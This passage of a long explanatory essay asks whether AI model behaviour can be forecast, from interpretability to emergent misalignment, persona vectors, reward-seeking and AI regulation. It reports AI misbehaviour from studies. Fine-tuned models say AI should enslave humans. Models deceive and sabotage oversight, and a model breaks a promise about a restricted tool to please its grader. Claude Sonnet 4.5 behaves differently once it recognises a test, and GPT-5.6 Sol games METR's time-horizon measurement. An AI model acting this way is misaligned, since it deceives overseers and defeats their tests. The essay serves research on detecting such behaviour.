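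Li and colleagues also got part of the explanation wrong. Simpler, linear probes had misread at least a fifth of the squares, so the researchers concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes work if they are trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. The earlier predictions about altered boards had still come true, so correct predictions do not guarantee that the whole explanation is right.

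Other researchers later studied how the network works out the state of the board. They suspect that it combines many narrow rules rather than following a general procedure. One neuron, for example, becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then makes the network more likely to represent B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the same player. The rule doesn't apply to similar positions elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes gives the wrong result, which later layers usually correct. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also has a more general method.

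If they are right, the board is a good summary for predicting the network's usual moves, even though the mechanism behind it is untidy. The rare illegal moves might then occur in unusual positions that the narrow rules handle badly. Someone could list such positions in advance and check whether the errors fall there. This would be a fair test of the explanation, because an outsider who always predicts a legal move would miss every error.

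### Forecasts from inside and outside

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares internal and external predictions of when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model, has given a wrong answer. It uses five tasks whose mechanisms researchers had already explained at least in part. In one, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits.

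For the external prediction, they used the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its answer. Their best internal method works like this:

1. Find the part of the model's activity that carries an important intermediate result, such as how the price compares with one of the limits.
2. Copy that part from a new prompt into several prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Check whether the model now gives the answers that the copied result implies. If it often doesn't, predict that its answer to the new prompt is wrong.

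They also trained an ordinary probe on the activity at the last token of the prompt, without using any knowledge of the mechanism. They scored every method by how often it would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. These are some of the results for prompts that differed from the ones used to set up the methods:

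| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Known mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| John and Mary task, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU exam, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The confidence scores are the best from the four versions Huang and colleagues tried. The method that used the mechanism came first in eight of the ten changed conditions.

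The probe also had access to the model's activity, but in three of these four cases it did no better than confidence. Most of the advantage therefore came from knowing which part of the activity mattered. The advantage was smaller where researchers knew less. On ordinary MMLU questions, which cover many unrelated subjects, the internal methods scored no higher than confidence, which scored 0.81.

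This is good evidence that explanations can help predict errors on unfamiliar inputs, but the test was narrow. The method checked answers the model had already given, so it could not warn of errors in advance. Confidence is also a weak baseline, because someone without access to the model's internals could reword the question several times or ask another model to check the answer.

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) used preregistered tests to compare forecasts from internal activity with forecasts from text, and neither was consistently better.

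An outside forecaster can also improve with training. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to read one example of a model's written reasoning and predict how often the model would give the same answer if it ran again, and how much its answer would change if a particular part of the prompt were deleted. To get the correct results for training, they ran the model ten times on each prompt and, for the deletion task, ten times on each shortened version.

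Levy and colleagues compared the forecasters with other predictors on two small reasoning models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B. The forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text. They also beat two simple measurements from a single point in the model's output, which were the model's confidence in the answer and the attention from the answer to each part of the prompt.

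However, each of these forecasters began as a copy of the model whose behaviour it was to predict, and the forecasts got worse when the researchers started from random parameters instead. The forecasters therefore benefited from the model's internals without anyone having to understand them, which supports the sceptics' claim that prediction doesn't always require explanation. It is less clear whether an explanation would have produced better forecasts, because Levy and colleagues did not compare their forecasters with a method based on known circuits.

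Outsiders can also forecast rare harmful answers from a small sample of prompts. Barez and colleagues describe work by Jones and others, who measured how likely a model was to answer each prompt in such a sample harmfully. The highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so they could extrapolate the risk to as many as 1,000 times more prompts. A forecast based on the model's internals would have to improve on this method as well.

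### A contest between forecasters

Knowledge of a model's internals will probably sometimes be essential. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that records of internal activity could distinguish two models that behave identically in every test, if the models compute their answers in systematically different ways. The paper doesn't claim that current tools can do this reliably.

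A developer could test whether such knowledge improves prediction for frontier models by giving the same new model to three teams. A behaviour team could run the model as often as it liked, read its reasoning and train forecasters on the results. A probe team could also record the model's internal activity and train classifiers on it, but would have no explanations of how the model works. A mechanism team could use everything, including features, circuits and experiments on the model's internals. Once the teams had fixed their methods, an independent group would write several thousand new situations, and each team would submit its forecasts before anyone ran the model on those situations.

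The contest could be scored by letting each team flag, say, 200 of 10,000 situations and counting how many of the model's failures it caught. This would be better than counting correct forecasts, because if the model misbehaves in only 100 of the situations, a team that always predicts good behaviour will be right 99% of the time. If the behaviour team caught 40 of the 100 failures, the probe team 45 and the mechanism team 70, and models from other developers gave similar results, that would be strong evidence that explanations improve prediction. If there were only ten failures in total, a lead of seven to four could easily be luck.

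A well-behaved model might not fail often enough for this contest. The organisers could then borrow from auditing games, in which one group trains a hidden objective into a model and others search for it. Neuron-based tools have already helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. In the contest, teams would also have to predict in which situations the model would act on the objective. Planted objectives may be easier to find than habits that arise by accident, so the contest should include both.

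The teams should then predict the behaviour of the developer's next model, with a fixed and fairly short time to prepare. *The Clock and the Pizza* suggests that the mechanism team's explanations may not apply to the new model. If the team could still beat the others without months of new analysis, developers could use its methods before each release.

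## Can unintended behaviour be predicted from training?

Before training a model, a developer may want to predict what the trained model will be inclined to do, based on the starting model, the training data and the rewards. Dispositions such as dishonesty are in one respect harder to forecast than abilities, because developers usually have tests for the abilities they train, while a disposition can arise as a side effect that nobody thought to test for.

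### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the best-known side effect of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model about subjects other than programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. These answers included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

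The introduction to AXRP's 2025 interview *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology* describes the model as "acting comically evil". The team called the effect emergent misalignment. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports rates as high as 50% for a newer model, GPT-4.1.

The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user explained that it was for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its summary of the experiment that neither this data nor secure code produced the broad effect, so the flawed code alone did not cause the change. The model seems to have learned from what the answers implied about whoever was giving them, since an assistant that slips a security hole into a stranger's program is malicious, but one that gives a teacher a bad example for a class is helpful.

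The effect also varied between models. It was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model that gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time. It was almost absent in the smaller GPT-4o mini. In another variant, the training answers were insecure only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model was misaligned almost only when that phrase was present, so a developer who tested it without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

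Before publishing, Betley and colleagues gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising. This is better evidence than people's later recollections of what they expected, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have guessed it. But it is evidence only that experts failed to predict the effect with the knowledge of early 2025, and researchers have learned a lot about it since.

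### How general the effect is

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

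They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Merely wishing for more power did not count.

Safety training made little difference to how misaligned GPT-4o became after fine-tuning on bad advice, which suggests that the fine-tuning did not just undo that training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, mainly because of a few narrow problems.

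Reinforcement learning produced the effect too. The researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader (an automated judge that scores answers) that rewarded wrong advice. The result is surprising because the model receives only a single number for each answer it writes, whereas in fine-tuning it imitates thousands of complete answers, which could carry many hints about the character behind them. Wang and colleagues suggest that so little information is enough because the model already contains a representation of a misaligned character, and training only has to bring it out.

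Training on real coding tasks that rewarded cheating did not lead to broad misalignment, although it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. When the training data mixed correct and incorrect answers, the outcome depended on the proportion. Someone relying on the simple rule "bad data makes a bad model" would have mispredicted several of these cases.

### Finding the persona inside the model

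Wang and colleagues went on to look for the cause inside GPT-4o, with a sparse autoencoder that split the activity of its middle layer into 2.1 million features. Their procedure compares a model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Give both versions the same 44 questions and record how active each feature is.
2. Rank the features by how much their average activity rose, and keep 1,000 candidates.
3. Strengthen each candidate in the original model and see whether misalignment appears. Weaken it in the fine-tuned model and see whether misalignment declines.
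4. Read the texts that most activate the features that pass.

Ten features stood out, and several were linked to misaligned characters. The researchers called the most effective one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The reasoning models' written reasoning sometimes included a name for such a character, for example "bad boy persona". Fine-tuning on only 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused in a model.

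The toxic persona feature was active in every emergently misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, and its activity on a single prompt could separate these models from the others. Its activity sometimes rose before the team's questions produced any misaligned answers, so they propose using it as an early warning.

That is a real but limited advance in prediction. The warning comes only after at least some of the training. The method also could not have predicted the first case, because the researchers found the feature by comparing normal models with ones that were already misaligned. It could help with the next dataset if the problem involves the same persona.

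### Forecasting the shift from the data

Later in 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, made the forecast before training in *Persona Vectors*. They mainly studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, they had an AI model write pairs of instructions, one calling for the trait and the other for its opposite. They gave a model both kinds of instruction with the same questions and recorded its internal activity as it answered. They then subtracted the average activity under the opposing instructions from the average under the instructions calling for the trait. The result is the persona vector, v, which Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising Evans's research, compares to "something like an internal dial". Representation engineering uses the same subtraction to find a pattern for honesty.

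To make a forecast, the researchers measured how far the training answers lay along v, compared with the answers the model would have given by itself. If v has a length of 1, the projection difference for a dataset of N examples is

ΔP = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ the answer in the dataset, yᵢ′ the model's own answer, and a the model's average activity over an answer. Suppose, with only two neurons, that v = (0.6, 0.8). If the dataset's answer produces the activity (2, 1), its projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If the model's own answer produces (1, 0.5), its projection is 1. The difference is 1, so training on this example should push the model towards the trait. The subtraction matters because a dataset can contain unpleasant answers that are no worse than what the model would have written anyway, and training on those should change little.

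Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a range of datasets, some of which contained nothing worse than mistakes in mathematics. They reported correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between how far a model's activity moved along a persona vector during fine-tuning and how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards. Correlations in this range account for about 58% to 94% of the variation between models. But the movement can be measured only after training, so a forecast has to use the projection difference, which needs no training and also correlated strongly with the final trait scores.

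Vectors for the wrong trait also predicted fairly well, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.86. Bad traits tended to rise together, so the vectors probably detect, in part, a general worsening of behaviour. This may not matter to a developer deciding whether to use a dataset, but the method is worse at predicting which trait will appear than the highest correlations suggest.

Simply reading the training data would have been little help in predicting the effect of insecure code, since the outcome surprised expert readers. Reading may fail altogether when one model is trained on another's output, which developers often do to make cheaper models. In one experiment, a model acquired its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers the teacher had generated. Qureshi points out that removing a misaligned teacher's visibly bad outputs may therefore not be enough, and that an unwanted trait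 may pass to one student model and not to another. A projection uses the model's own response to the text, so it could in principle detect a pattern that readers can't see.

The larger weakness is that someone has to name the trait before persona vectors can test for it. Persona vectors might well have flagged the insecure code dataset if someone had thought to check whether it would make a model evil, but few people in 2024 would have thought to check a programming dataset for that.

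### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

The remaining question is why a model learns to be malicious in general when its training data only requires it to be malicious in code. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn only the narrow behaviour if training penalises it for changing its answers on other subjects, but otherwise it learns the broad one.

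They then found that the broad solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one for a change of the same size in the model, and that random disturbances to the change degraded its performance less. The broad solution also had a larger effect on the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that general malice was a more useful concept in pretraining than malice limited to medicine.

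This explanation resembles the account of grokking that Varma and colleagues used to predict ungrokking, where training also settled on whichever mechanism performed the task with smaller parameters. It could become a forecasting method. Before fine-tuning on a new dataset, a developer could list broad and narrow lessons that would fit the data and estimate which would need smaller parameters in that particular model. So far, the comparison has only explained a result that was already known. A good test would be a dataset for which the theory predicts that the narrow lesson needs smaller parameters, so broad misalignment should not appear even though the data looks just as bad.

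Good behaviour can also generalise broadly. In June 2026 researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, in realistic conversations about subjects like health and law. On over 80% of more than 50 separate tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, their model did better than one trained with the same computing power but without this data. The training already covered many subjects, so the result is not the exact reverse of emergent misalignment, but it makes it less likely that only bad behaviour generalises broadly. In general, language models may learn what kind of character would give the rewarded answer.

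### Does the model want what its grader wants?

During reinforcement learning, the model may also learn about the grader. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and one that tries to get a high score from the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Their behaviour differs when the grader is mistaken or absent.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Models sometimes reveal this in their written reasoning. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about the conflict and answered 4. But a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down, so the researchers at Apollo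 Research and OpenAI wanted a measure based on behaviour.

The researchers changed the model's beliefs about what the grader prefers by fine-tuning it on invented news articles, memos and academic papers, with about 4,600 documents for each belief. They couldn't simply state the preferences in a prompt, because capable models often suspect they are being tested and choose whatever they think will look good. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond to it, because the model might have imitated those responses.

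Their early attempts failed in an instructive way. Told that one authority preferred a certain style of code, a model would infer that everyone else preferred it too. So they set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader G prefers a feature f, such as double quotation marks, while the developer D prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

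grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D opposes it) − rate of f (G opposes f, D prefers it)

If the first copy uses double quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the developer's wishes had the stronger effect. Averages over many tests use log-odds, because a rate near 100% has little room to rise however strong the preference.

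To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). On a set of short Python tasks, each model's gap was largest for the authority it had been trained to please. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that a second cheating model changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had internalised cheating less deeply.

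They then applied the measure to successive stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional European law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, so the training mainly strengthened the grader's influence.

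Quotation marks are harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task that it could complete only with that tool. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, one favouring honesty and the other completion of the task. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
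|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader, so a developer who saw only the 9% might mistake it for the more honest of the two. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had to either admit to bad results or falsify a report.

The study has some weaknesses. Documents on honesty probably made both copies more honest than usual, since after reading them, the earlier model broke fewer promises than before, whichever belief it held. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some other difference between the documents favoured one authority. The upward trend varied from test to test and comes from a single run.

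*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026), a first replication on a public model, found no such effect. It applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in amount or variety. Still, the result rules out the simplest forecast, that any reinforcement learning of this general type makes a model noticeably more reward-seeking, so a forecaster needs to know which conditions produce the effect.

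### A theory of which traits spread

The most direct attempt to find those conditions appeared one day before the Olmo result. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to let people compare measurements of those pressures, which they now argue about in words.

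An earlier and much simpler model from the same line of work, *Physics of RL*, offers a hypothesis about the conditions, which is that more varied training makes reward-seeking likelier to emerge, and shows how this could happen. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that don't. Let p be the share of reward-seeking attempts, r their average reward, and s the average reward of the rest, which rely on skills specific to the task. Then

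expected reward = p·r + (1 − p)·s

Training changes the model in whatever direction raises this quantity. If p and s each depend on an underlying score through an S-shaped curve, those scores rise at the rates

for p: a · p(1 − p)(r − s)

for s: b · (1 − p) · s(1 − s)

where a and b are constants for how easily each can be learned. The first formula contains most of the theory. Reward-seeking spreads only if it pays, meaning that r is greater than s, and it spreads slowly while it is rare, because p is then close to zero.

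Suppose a model reasons about reward in one attempt in a thousand, and that doing so raises its average reward from 0.3 to 0.6. If a and b are both 1, the score for reward-seeking rises at a rate of 0.0003 and the score for ordinary skill at 0.21, 700 times as fast. The model will probably get good at the task long before reward-seeking becomes common, and by then reward-seeking can add little to its reward.

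Now suppose there are 1,000 different environments, and that a habit of reasoning about reward learned in any one of them carries over fully to the rest, while ordinary skills don't carry over at all. Reward-seeking initially grows at a combined rate of 0.3, faster than the 0.21 at which each ordinary skill still improves. If the total amount of training is fixed, each environment supplies a thousandth as much practice, but this slows both equally, so reward-seeking still starts faster.

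In simulations, *Physics of RL* finds a regular relation between how rare reward-seeking is at the start and how many environments it takes for reward-seeking to become dominant. On a log-log plot, the boundary between where reward-seeking becomes dominant and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line, much like a scaling law.

The author describes the model's assumptions as strong and unrealistic. Real attempts don't divide neatly into two kinds, and skill in seeking reward probably depends on ordinary skill. One reader of the post objected that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks, so wide usefulness doesn't single out reward-seeking. This seems right, and it means variety in tasks should favour good general habits as well as bad ones. Another reader thought motives tied to a particular task might bring the best strategies to mind more easily than thoughts about reward.

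Other research suggests that such a theory will also have to account for how common each trait is before reinforcement learning begins. The factor p(1 − p) gives an advantage to traits that are already fairly common, and Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines a similar "rich-get-richer" effect. By this account, a forecast should start with careful measurements of the initial model. That could be laborious, because finding a trait that shows up once in a thousand attempts takes thousands of attempts.

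In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, in over 100 different ways, and observed them in more than 250 environments unlike those they were trained in. The agents' goals generalised according to the salient features of what they had seen. A well-known agent of this type learned to run to the right-hand end of a game level because the coin had always been there. The formulas above have no term for salience, although a grader that a model keeps encountering during training could be very salient.

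Van der Weij and colleagues report that experiments across reinforcement-learning pipelines support their decomposition. This gives it stronger evidence than *Physics of RL*, which had no measurements to test its formulas against. But a decomposition can pass such a test by correctly explaining changes that have already happened. Forecasting a new run also requires estimating the pressures before it starts.

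### What a confirmed forecast would look like

*Physics of RL* recommends starting with small language models in which researchers can measure, or even set, how well each trait pays and how far it carries over, and then moving to the largest runs. The decisive step could look like this:

1. Take a model that has had no reinforcement learning and measure how often it reasons about its grader, how much reward this brings, and how far the habit spreads after brief training in one environment.
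2. Plan two runs with the same computing power, one with 20 kinds of task and one with 2,000.
3. File a forecast of the grader gap at several stages of each run, with a range, before either begins.
4. Have a separate team measure the gaps without seeing the forecast.

The theory would pass if the more varied run developed the larger gap and both gaps fell within narrow ranges. Its predictions should also be more accurate than simply assuming that the new model will have the same gap as the developer's previous one. Each run needs to be repeated with several seeds, since some abilities appear in one run and not in the next, and the same may be true of dispositions.

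In a third run, the lab would design its tasks so that reasoning about the grader earns no extra reward, which would make the test much harder to pass by luck. In the simple model r − s is then zero, and reward-seeking shouldn't spread at all, however varied the tasks. If it spread anyway, the theory would be missing an important cause. The Olmo result allows a similar but cheaper test, because Olmo's developers have documented its training thoroughly. Someone who has not yet studied how Olmo behaves could work out from its data and rewards how large a gap the theory predicts, and then do the same for the next open model before its reinforcement learning begins.

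## Must public debate and law wait for the science?

Legislators are already writing rules for models whose dispositions nobody can reliably forecast. One argument holds that claims about emergent behaviour lack solid grounds until researchers have classified and explained it, which implies that these legislators are acting too early. But people often have good grounds for a decision about something they can't explain, so one could accept the rest of the argument and still reject the conclusion that legislators should wait.

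### A voiceover and a letter

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two cases of public confusion about emergent abilities. In one, a voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes* said that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". CSET points out that no scientific definition of emergence ever included self-teaching. The skills did surprise developers, but they came from a training process the developers had designed and started.

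The science committee of the US House of Representatives made the opposite mistake when it wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked Wei and colleagues' paper on emergent abilities. It was referring to an analysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who had argued that some jumps come from the choice of metric and left open whether others are real. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing metrics "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence".

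The committee's misreading appeared in a letter to NIST, the US standards agency, about a grant for AI safety research to the think tank RAND. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a press report, the lawmakers expected NIST to hold safety researchers to the same standards as other federally funded scientists. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process. In its 2024 call for proposals, DARPA made nearly the same claim as the committee.

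These cases are clearer evidence of confusion than of harm. It is reasonable to ask for competition for grants, and nobody has shown that NIST would have acted differently if the committee had read the paper correctly. Waiting for better science would not have prevented either mistake, because the papers already contained the corrections.

### When a rule aims at the wrong thing

The better argument for waiting is that new laws might rely on findings that hold only for some models. Suppose a legislature had read Wei and colleagues' list in 2022, decided that three-digit addition was dangerous, and regulated only models with at least 13 billion parameters, the threshold on the list. That threshold came from one family of models. By 2025, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters could do simple additions almost perfectly, and the law would not have covered them.

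A regulator who believed that every jump in ability was an artefact of scoring could also mistakenly let developers test a model rarely during training and extrapolate between tests. Infrequent tests could miss changes like those in the OLMo model, which lost an ability and regained it within a short stretch of training.

In a note for Max Planck Law, Daria Kim warns that lawyers who think agency or personality is emerging in AI systems may start asking what those systems are responsible for. She wants them to ask instead how the law should deal with human causation that has become "increasingly dispersed and distanced", since many people shape a system and may be far removed from what it eventually does.

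Kim also insists that legal analysis needs a credible account of the technology, but the account Kim relies on is modest. On that account, a network's outputs follow from its parameters, its inputs and the rules of computation, with some added randomness, and no new force acts at the level of the whole system. Researchers knew this long before anyone traced a circuit in a language model. A court therefore doesn't have to wait for an explanation of a model's behaviour before asking who trained it, who released it and what they knew about it.

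### Waiting is also a choice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote to inform governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". The law firm Wiggin explains in its summary that the technology advances rapidly while evidence about new risks and how to reduce them emerges slowly. Rules made too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't say which error is worse. It also makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026*.

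A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let q be the probability that a danger is real, H the harm it would do while the government waits, e the share of that harm a rule would prevent, and K the cost of the rule if the danger turns out not to be real. Ignoring the cost of a rule that proves necessary, acting now is better when

q · e · H > (1 − q) · K

Suppose the harm would be nine times as large as the cost. A rule that prevented all of the harm would be worth having if the danger were more than 10% likely. If the rule prevented only half the harm, the danger would have to be more than 18% likely, and if it prevented a tenth, more than 53%. Misunderstanding the phenomenon reduces the share of the harm that a rule prevents, so it can weaken the case for the rule even when the danger is real.

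The result changes when H is enormous. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and expects the answers to arrive too late. With a harm that large, even people who think 50% is far too high could favour acting now, as long as the rule would do some good. But the same arithmetic would justify costly rules against almost any imaginable catastrophe. Legislators therefore still need evidence that a danger is more than imaginable, and observed behaviour can provide some of it.

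Waiting also makes sense only if the missing knowledge is likely to arrive in time. Holtzman and colleagues thought that cataloguing the behaviour of 2023's models would take decades.

### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane worked out its main mechanism only in 1971. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but researchers still disagree about exactly how these drugs cause unconsciousness.

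Experience and, later, controlled trials took the place of an explanation. If n patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, we can be 95% confident that its true rate p is below roughly 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. For a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases, that limit is about one in 1,000. This reasoning doesn't require knowing how the drug works, but it does require future patients to resemble those in the trial.

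Lawmakers can act before the science is complete, as they did after the thalidomide disaster. In the late 1950s doctors in many countries began giving this sedative to pregnant women, although its maker had not properly tested it in pregnancy, and it caused severe malformations in thousands of children. In 1962 the US Congress responded by requiring drug makers to show in controlled studies that their products work. It didn't require them to explain how, and biologists identified thalidomide's main target in the body only in 2010.

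AI researchers can run similar trials. CSET describes a RAND experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The models of the time did not seem to help. The experiment provided useful evidence about a dangerous ability without anyone having to know how the models worked or whether the ability would count as emergent.

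The experiment also shows a weakness in the comparison with medicine. Researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run it, and by then developers were working on other models. A drug stays the same molecule for decades, so a slow trial remains relevant. CSET adds that simple techniques discovered after training, such as telling a model to "think step by step", can make it much better at a task. A model may therefore gain abilities after it has been tested, even if nobody changes its parameters.

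The most important difference is that a model, unlike a drug, can recognise that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in Anthropic's alignment tests only after researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. The formula above would have given false reassurance, because the model might have behaved differently outside the tests.

### The missing instruments

Tests can take the place of explanations only if they are good, and many are not. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) says better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI are urgently needed. Osborne, a professor at Oxford, writes in a profile for the Future of Life Institute that capable observers disagree about what today's models can do, and that evidence rarely settles the matter because it is "thin and poorly calibrated". On this view, the public debate needs better measurements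 more than it needs explanations of how the models work.

Some of the trouble comes from ordinary carelessness. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, many benchmarks rest on unclear definitions or weak analytical methods. This matters for law because the EU's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks". *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that evaluators make little use of metrology, the science of measurement, which helps other fields compare results. Careful definitions would help with both problems. They require some of the classification that the central argument demands, but only of what a test measures, not of what happens inside the network.

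Other problems get worse as models improve. In June 2026 METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete alone. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that the model kept finding ways to score well without doing the work, so the estimates ran from about 11 hours to more than 270, and METR dismissed them as meaningless. A law that limited models to tasks of, say, 100 hours could not have been applied to this one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that oversight by benchmark generally has this weakness, because models learn to perform for the tests, and that regulators should govern through continuing inquiry.

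Knowledge of a model's internals could help here by showing whether a good result came from ability, cheating or recognising the test. This requires much less than a full explanation of the model, as the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed.

The US Senate's roadmap for AI policy suggested that opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires "a clear understanding" of how an automated system operates. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball replies that demanding a full explanation would be a mistake. He argues that neural networks, like markets, have an order that nobody designed in detail, and that rules expecting perfect explainability are "unlikely to age well". He does expect engineers to make the systems fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable.

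Part of Ball's case rests on computational irreducibility, which does not rule out useful forecasts. The practical conclusion still holds, since today's tools give satisfying explanations for only some of a large model's answers. But a law can require explanations that don't involve tracing a model's circuits. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the bank can run it again with a higher income to see whether the answer changes, which gives the applicant something to act on.

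### What the EU's code asks of developers

The most detailed rules so far are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out dozens of duties. Those that bear most directly on emergent behaviour make different demands on the science:

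| Duty | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Test models in an open-ended way for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties" | Tests |
| Define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached | A classification of dangerous abilities, and tests for them |
| Estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far | A forecast of abilities |
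| Describe how future models may differ in capabilities and propensities | A forecast of abilities and dispositions |
| Give outside evaluators access after release, including to a version with the fewest safety measures | Tests |

A developer could carry out all of these without explaining the model's mechanisms. The code needs to classify abilities by their consequences, for example by how much they help someone planning an attack. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether an ability appeared suddenly or whether a short description of the network exists. The code uses the disputed word "emergent", but the definition makes very little difference, because a tester who finds a dangerous behaviour has to report it under any definition.

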